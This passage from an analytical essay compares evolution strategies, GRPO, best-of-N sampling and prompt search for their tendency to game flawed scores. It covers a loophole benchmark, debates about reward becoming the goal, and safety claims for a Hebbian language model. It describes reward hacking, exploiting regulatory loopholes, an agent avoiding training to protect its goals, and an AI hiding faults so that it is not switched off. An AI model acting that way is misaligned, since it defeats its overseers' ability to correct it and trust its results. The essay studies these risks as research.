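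Another commenter asks what happens if one copy in a thousand finds an exploit worth 100 while the others score 1. With 30 copies per step, that would happen about 30 times in 1,000 steps. Each time, the copy that finds the exploit gets a z-score of 5.4 and each of the others gets −0.19. With α at half of σ, as in the conciseness test, the model moves about 9% of the way towards the exploit. If every point beyond a certain distance in that direction exploits the score, finding the exploit again becomes about two and a half times as likely. An exploit that covers a very small region might be hard to find again, but the model would keep moving towards one that covers a wide region.

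Legitimate skills can be sensitive to noise too. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. After 500 steps, copies with as much added noise as was used in training scored several standard deviations below the original. For much of the training, every copy did worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving because the update uses only how the copies compare with one another. An evolution strategy can therefore find a skill that its own noise damages, and it could presumably find a noise-sensitive exploit in the same way.

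The Sudoku result also shows that this kind of evolution does more than select the fittest copy. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model towards only the best of the 30 copies, scaling the step to its usual size, it learned less than when they used the weighted average. Averaging keeps the component of each step along the gradient and cancels much of the noise.

Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which an evolution strategy trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights. Its solutions tolerated random changes to the weights better than those found by estimating the gradient at a single point. This supports the mathematics of blurring, but a network can tolerate such changes and still exploit a flawed score.

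### Similar accuracy with very different weights

Direct comparisons confirm that the evolution strategy and GRPO find different solutions. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used each method to train a 4-billion-weight model on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. Both methods reached similar accuracy on individual tasks. But the evolution strategy had moved the weights a total distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after all four, compared with 1 and 1.84 for GRPO.

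Most of that movement is a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive that the squared distance in directions irrelevant to the task should grow as α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights and T the number of steps. For d = 4 billion, α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task, the formula gives a distance of 87 after one task and 173 after four, almost exactly what they measured. Mixing the final weights of the two models in various proportions caused no sharp drop in accuracy, so the extra distance mattered little for these tasks.

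On the first task, the evolution strategy drifted less than GRPO in KL divergence (0.21 compared with 0.38), which agrees with the conciseness test. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Over the four tasks, the evolution strategy's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy improved and GRPO got worse. Off-task drift varied a lot between the three runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had already reported forgetting in smaller models.

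This weakens another claim by Qiu and colleagues, that models tuned by evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They measured drift only on short questions like those used in training. Random changes to billions of weights aren't aimed at finding an exploit, but they could still damage earlier safety training.

Models trained with evolution strategies may also give more varied answers than those trained with reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They counted a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers was right. On school-level problems, the evolution strategy typically caught up with reinforcement learning at k = 2 and did better with more attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026)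 also found that evolution strategies kept a broader range of reasoning than GRPO.

Those tests rewarded correct answers, so the results bear on gaming only indirectly. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever scores best, which would be harmful if the best-scoring answer were an exploit. A model with more varied output can still produce more of the honest answers, but it may also produce more exploits for someone to find by sampling many answers and picking the one with the highest score.

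### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-N sampling is itself an optimiser. A fixed model produces N answers and the system returns the one that scores highest, without using gradients or changing any weights. It can return only answers that the model already produces, but rare ones become more likely to appear as N grows. An exploit that occurs in 0.5% of answers has a 39% chance of appearing at least once among 100.

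Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, built an example with five possible answers and two flawed scores:

| Answer | Probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true value of a single random answer is 0.31. Selecting by score A from eight answers raises it to 0.68, because c is usually selected. With 100 answers it drops to 0.29, and with 1,000 to 0.10, because by then the almost worthless answer e is nearly always in the batch. Selecting by score B lowers the true value to 0.18 with just two answers, because a is the model's answer half the time.

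Wahi tried two other kinds of search on the same numbers. One, a rough model of training the weights, could change the probabilities freely. Under score A, its true value reached 0.67, then fell to 0.40 with further optimisation. The other, a rough model of rewriting the prompt, could only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction by a limited amount. Its true value ended at 0.60 under score A, higher than either other method at full strength, but at only 0.04 under score B.

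Distance from the original model is also an unreliable measure of gaming. Choosing the best of eight by score A shifts the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 1.11 and more than doubles the true value, while choosing the better of two by score B shifts them by only 0.17 and cuts the true value by over 40%. Low drift in the conciseness test is therefore weak evidence of low gaming, except where the exploit lies far from normal behaviour.

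Wahi also describes a real system that improved its own prompts without changing any weights. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's approval rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Four kinds of search on the same rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes strategies under written rules and is scored on the outcome. Thirty-two settings use real regulations without the later amendments that closed loopholes. Another 20 have planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those set in fictional worlds. The prompts ask for a good score and never mention loopholes.

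Four methods had the same budget of attempts. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights with a relative of GRPO. Best-of-N used a single large batch of samples from the unchanged model. Iterative prompting kept the weights fixed but told the model which earlier loopholes were now closed. Evolutionary prompt search also kept them fixed and had a language model mutate and recombine a population. The main measure was recall, the percentage of known loopholes that each method found:

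| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-N | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Reinforcement learning found the most known loopholes in the historical rules. It was also the most precise there, with 90.85% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 84.34% for best-of-N. But best-of-N found nearly 90% as many of those loopholes without any training, and it beat reinforcement learning by 8.5 points on the fictional rules. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice between these two methods. When Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to four other models, recall on the historical rules was between 46% and 52%.

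A language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole. It agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so judging errors probably don't explain the broad pattern. The 7.5-point lead on the historical rules is less certain, because going from complete failure to complete success in just two or three of the 32 settings would produce a lead of about that size.

SocioHack doesn't contradict the conciseness result, because none of its methods perturbs weights as an evolution strategy does. The studies also use different measures, since Qiu and colleagues measured whether a trained model ended up gaming a score, whereas SocioHack's recall counts how many different exploits a search finds along the way. SocioHack does rule out the broader idea that a system is safe from gaming because its search uses no gradients. The definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues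 already implied this in theory.

The studies also differ on how much it helps to keep the trained model close to the original. A small KL penalty stopped a model trained with GRPO from writing nonsense symbols. In three of SocioHack's historical settings, a similar restraint made little difference to how many loopholes reinforcement learning found. The most effective defence, making the model's sampling less random, only reduced average recall from 70% to 57%. Staying close to the original probably works better against nonsense symbols because they are far from anything the original model would write, whereas a loophole strategy can be ordinary, fluent prose.

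*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that gaming is a structural result of giving capable models proxy objectives, not a product of particular training choices. That is probably too strong if it means that training choices don't affect how much gaming occurs. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates changed direction much more in runs that gamed a mathematics reward than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the gaming and better preserved real performance, while the search still used gradients throughout.

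A fair test of evolution strategies would train them and GRPO on the same flawed reward and report every run, including the hacked ones. It would compare true performance at equal levels of reward and continue until the reward was close to its maximum. It would also include at least one exploit that still works when noise is added to the weights, because the blurring from that noise should not protect against it.

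## What this means for claims about alignment

People who hear that a system learns without a written loss can jump to the conclusion that there is no loss function and so nothing to game, or that the system optimises a hidden objective and so will game it. Hardly anyone seems to defend either view in exactly those words, but similar claims appear in arguments about AI safety.

### No loss function, so nothing to game

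A reader of *Response to Blake Richards*, a 2022 essay by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commented that specifying a correct loss function is the wrong way to think about alignment. The reader argued that "a system's architecture matters much more than its loss function" in making it dangerous. Someone who accepts this view could easily conclude that an architecture with no loss function has no alignment problem.

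A score can influence a system's behavior even when its learning rule doesn't use one. Najarro and Risi's walking robots had no loss or reward while they operated, but an evolutionary algorithm had already used a score to shape their learning rules. Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several outputs, can find an exploit without changing any weights.

Nothing can push a Hebbian unit towards exploiting a score if no signal about results reaches its weights and nobody chooses between copies of it, because no score can then affect the unit. It can still fail, as the alarm in the restaurant kitchen did when cooking smoke made it useless.

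### It optimises something, so it will game it

Sun and Firestone, by contrast, wrote that prediction-error minimisation can be "hacked". Byrnes makes a more general argument about written objectives in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI revised in January 2026. Byrnes sees no principled difference between meeting a specification cleverly and meeting it through a loophole, so a search that finds clever solutions will also find loopholes. One evolutionary search for image classifiers produced a program that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Another program learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game.

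Both programs came from a process that tried different behaviours and kept those that scored well. A learning rule with an implicit objective may involve no such process, which is why Oja's rule can lower output variance once the alarm's output affects its inputs.

Gaming also requires an aim that the quantity stands for. Some language models have memory layers that reduce the squared error between a stored value and what a lookup returns. The easiest way to keep that error at zero would be to make every value zero, because an empty table would then return the correct value for every lookup. The memory's update can't do this because it changes only the table, while other parts of the network produce the values.

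Suppose an engineer takes low recall error as a sign of a good memory and adds it to the training loss. Gradient descent can then reduce the error by shrinking the values, although the next-token loss will counteract this if smaller values make the model's predictions worse. Recall error could be measured before this change, but it became gameable only when the engineer began training on it.

### Byrnes and Richards on brain-like AI

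The brain is the most important example of a learner whose loss function, if it has one, was not written by an engineer. Asterisk magazine describes Byrnes's theory that the brain has two main parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. In this theory, squirrels and humans have similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things.

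Byrnes expects that people will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same plan. *Response to Blake Richards* compares this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns to win at chess under one reward function and would learn to lose under another. Programmers will be able to give a brain-like AGI any reward function they like, but nobody knows which one would make it try to bring about a good future, or even which one would guarantee that it isn't trying to exterminate humanity.

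This argument applies whether the cortex uses backpropagation or a local rule, because the steering signals respond to what happens to the animal. That makes them outcome feedback, like the reward in the reward-modulated alarm. A brain-like system could therefore learn entirely by local rules and still have the problem Byrnes describes.

According to Byrnes, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, firmly believes that the cortex learns by adjusting its parameters to minimise one or more loss functions. But in the podcast interview that prompted Byrnes's essay, Richards doubted that one system could ever do everything people might want, and he was more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting badly on its own.

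*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. It argues that AI depends on people for energy, chips and raw materials, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and preserve humanity. To manage without people, it would need full automation of mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each major step towards that. The paper still supports research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation.

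Their argument concerns what a badly designed AI could do, while Byrnes's concerns what it would try to do, so both could be partly right. The main disagreement is over whether people could correct their mistakes in time. Byrnes describes today's practice as a loop: developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. This works until an agent can plan around the possibility that someone will switch it off, perhaps by hiding that anything is wrong. Physical checkpoints have an advantage here, because a fully automated chip industry would be much harder to hide than a bad motive. But those checkpoints protect against extinction, and an AI could do a lot of harm by gaming its reward long before it reached one.

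### Is there a correct loss function?

The reader who stressed architecture also suspected that no well-defined loss function would stay aligned under unlimited optimisation. Byrnes thought this was possible but was less sure, since most humans don't want to exterminate humanity, and Byrnes doubted that a much smarter human with ordinary social instincts would reliably come to want that.

The reader proposed a thought experiment in which one person chooses a reward function and another designs an agent. If the reward function comes first, the reader argued, the designer can always build an agent that earns a very high reward and destroys the world. If the agent comes first, the designer can choose one that is useful with the correct reward function and never destroys the world under any reward function.

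Byrnes answered that the second claim is trivial if "useful" means slightly useful, because a very weak agent would satisfy it. If it means powerful enough to count as AGI, Byrnes said, the reader is claiming to have solved AGI safety. Byrnes agreed that no one can predict an agent's behaviour from its reward function alone, and was asking about reward functions for a specific brain-like design. The two positions are closer than they seem, since that design's architecture includes loss functions for its parts, such as sensory prediction error for the world model.

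Byrnes now considers the reward function only half of the problem. "Outer alignment" means that the reward agrees with what the designers intended, and "inner alignment" means that the value function, the learned part that judges plans, agrees with the reward. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, an AI that lost reward whenever someone caught it lying may have learned to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught.

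Perfect inner alignment would also cause problems, because a value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to hacking the reward system. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each change to the value function by whether it brings the function closer to what they intend, even if it makes the function's reward predictions worse.

Byrnes also now believes that any reward based only on outward behaviour will produce a badly misaligned AGI, and that the only hope is rewards that depend partly on what the system is thinking. Byrnes admits this is a bold claim. Rewards of this kind aren't necessarily safe, since curiosity is one and makes the safety problem worse. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) adds "reward function design" to the research programmes that Byrnes recommends. It also warns that a system that never stops learning will be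 trained partly by the real world, whatever its designers chose for its "childhood". The same applies to any Hebbian system whose weights keep changing after release.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that reward shapes a learner without necessarily becoming its goal. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Training a robot to leave a maze will probably strengthen the computations that distinguish exits from walls, because those determined which way the robot turned. There is no similar reason to expect it to strengthen computations about the reward signal itself. A robot that wanted to reach exits and one that wanted reward could earn the same reward in training, so the designers can't tell from the score which one they have.

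Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't always produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things. A learner that understands its own training might even protect its existing goals. For example, an agent that has learned to seek raspberries worth 1 point each might stay out of a maze containing a blueberry worth 100, because getting the blueberry would train it to want blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries.

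One objection is that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it should also be able to predict the reward, and so should go for the blueberry. Turner's defenders reply that the agent acts on its learned value function, which may still favour raspberries.

A more serious objection, which doesn't depend on the maze, is that rewards are rarely perfect, so ordinary training includes cases where doing the task doesn't earn the most reward. In those cases, a capable system that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward will score higher than one that tries to do the task. That is a reason to expect gradient descent to favour reward-seeking, even without unusual exploration. This undermines the claim that there is no good reason to expect a reward-seeker, though it doesn't refute Turner's weaker claim that selection for reward can produce something else.

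The objection is much weaker for implicit objectives, because it depends on reward-seeking systems earning more reward and on training strengthening whatever earned it. Suppose a network learning by Oja's rule came to represent its own output variance and tried to raise it. The rule never compares one value of the variance with another, so raising it would not directly strengthen the behaviour. The inputs might change in a way that reinforced the behaviour, as they do for an alarm that already follows its own heat, but they might equally weaken it. Finding an implicit objective is therefore even weaker evidence that a system pursues a goal than finding a written reward.

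### Safety claims for language models with Hebbian memory

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes BDH, a language model developed at the company Pathway. As BDH reads, a Hebbian rule changes some of the connections between its neurons, and these changing connections are its entire working memory. Backpropagation sets the other connections beforehand, and they stay fixed during reading. BDH therefore has a written loss, next-token prediction, as well as the implicit objective of its memory.

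Kosowski and colleagues trained a version that matched transformers of the older GPT-2 design on language and translation, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They also found individual connections with a recognisable meaning. One strengthened when the text mentioned currencies, in both English and French. When they compared each of 50 sentences about currencies with each of 50 about other European politics, this connection was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time. Such connections could help people monitor the model, but a handful of them won't reveal what the whole model is doing.

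Pathway went much further in its launch announcement (2025). It said BDH "ensures a provable risk level" and shows how to overcome the "Paperclip Factory", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose harmless-sounding goal leads to disaster.

The research paper is more careful. It describes mathematical bounds on how often a model's reasoning fails over long periods as an "ultimate goal". The idea comes from physics, where the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though the paths of its molecules aren't. If BDH models approach some typical behaviour as they grow, short tests could indicate how a large model will behave over a long run. This works only if that typical behaviour exists and matches the models that training actually produces.

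Kosowski and colleagues prove that the linear attention in a BDH model with n neurons can distinguish at least about √n stored facts for nearly all inputs, and about n under stronger assumptions. For a model with 32,768 neurons, that is roughly 180 and 33,000 facts respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof covers only recall, and a system with excellent recall can still exploit a bad score.

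A limit on unpredictable behaviour wouldn't rule out gaming either, since the alarm that locks onto its own heat does so quite predictably. Kosowski and colleagues treat the paperclip disaster as reasoning that drifts away from the original task. But in Bostrom's story, the machine can reason perfectly well and cause the disaster by pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

They also warn that testing two models separately doesn't validate a system that combines them. In one of their own experiments, they joined an English–French model to an English–Portuguese one without further training. The combined model translated into English almost as well as the two original models, but it mixed up French, Portuguese and Spanish when translating from English. A small amount of extra training fixed the problem.

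With two attempts per puzzle, Pathway's newer model, *BDH-CQ* (2026), solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out rules from a few examples. The computed cost was $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, replicated the result. The company's 2025 announcement lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers, but a second person also reproduced the result. This is good evidence of cheap performance, but not of safety. The part of the study most relevant to predictability is its attempt to separate puzzles the model happened to get right from rules it applied consistently. In *Introducing BDH-CQ*, the company says it plans to extend the model to language and mathematics and promises to publish its failures.

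BDH also doesn't show that local learning can replace backpropagation in language models. Kosowski and colleagues removed only part of backpropagation. They stopped error signals from travelling back through earlier moments in the text, but still passed them back through the network's layers. With full backpropagation, models had a loss of about 0.35 when translating into English from a language they had been trained on. A model that predicted English without using the original sentence had a loss of about 0.65. Without the signals through time, the loss was between 0.75 and 1.05, and the model could no longer match concepts across languages. The researchers hadn't optimised the design for this kind of training, so better results may be possible. But as of late 2026, no leading language model is publicly known to have learned all its weights by local rules.

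### What a safety argument has to show

Researchers making a safety argument need to name the property they want to establish. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does this for a different kind of system. It announces a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. For a local learner, the corresponding property might be that it keeps serving its designers' aim and that nothing pushes it towards an exploit.

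The argument can start with the learning rule's average motion. In the alarm with the ventilator, let k be the ventilator's strength, so that the heat variance is 1 + ku, where u is again the square of the heat weight. (The earlier example used k = 4.) Under Oja's rule the average motion is then

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)(ku − 2)

If k is at most 2, this is negative for every u between 0 and 1, so any alarm that responds to smoke at all will end up following smoke. An engineer who can show that the ventilator is that weak has a limited proof of safety.

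The proof doesn't carry over to an alarm that learns from its results. Total output variance is now 3 − 2u + ku², and a learner that climbs it is safe from every such starting point only if k is at most 1. The two kinds of alarm compare as follows:

| Ventilator strength k | Oja's rule | Learning from total output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always smoke | always smoke |
| 1.5 | always smoke | heat if u starts above 0.67 |
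| 4 | heat if u starts above 0.5 | heat if u starts above 0.25 |

At k = 1.5, the alarm that learns from results can end up following heat, even though its output variance is lower (2.5) than if it followed smoke (3). An owner who kept only the highest-scoring alarms would remove those that follow heat at k = 1.5, but those that follow smoke at k = 4. Whether the alarm is safe depends on the rule, the feedback and the selection together.

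Engineers therefore have to find out which inputs the system's outputs can affect. A language model reading a fixed document can't change what comes next, but one that writes also reads its own words, and one that uses tools can change files, websites and people's replies. Engineers can hold the weights fixed, vary the outputs and measure how later inputs change. They need to measure for long enough, because a ten-minute test would miss the response of a ventilator that takes an hour to react.

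They also need a list of every point where results influence the system. For a model like BDH, these include the next-token loss, any later training on ratings, the choice of which version to release, and any process that generates several answers and keeps the best. Future designs may add more. Kosowski and colleagues suggest that the brain moves parts of its working memory into long-term storage when feedback has reinforced them. An engineer who copied this would let outcome feedback influence a memory that had previously changed only by a Hebbian rule.

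Finally, the designers need a measure of what they really want, and they have to keep it out of training and selection. This is hard because the ordinary cycle of testing and fixing is itself a form of selection. Suppose every version a team builds is faulty, but each has an independent 10% chance of passing the safety test. If the team keeps building versions until one passes, it has an 88% chance of approving a faulty one within 20 attempts.

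A suitable test for the alarm might be a series of real smouldering fires that give off smoke without heat, in buildings the designers didn't use for training or tuning. If an alarm fails and they change the design, they need to test the next version on new fires in new buildings.
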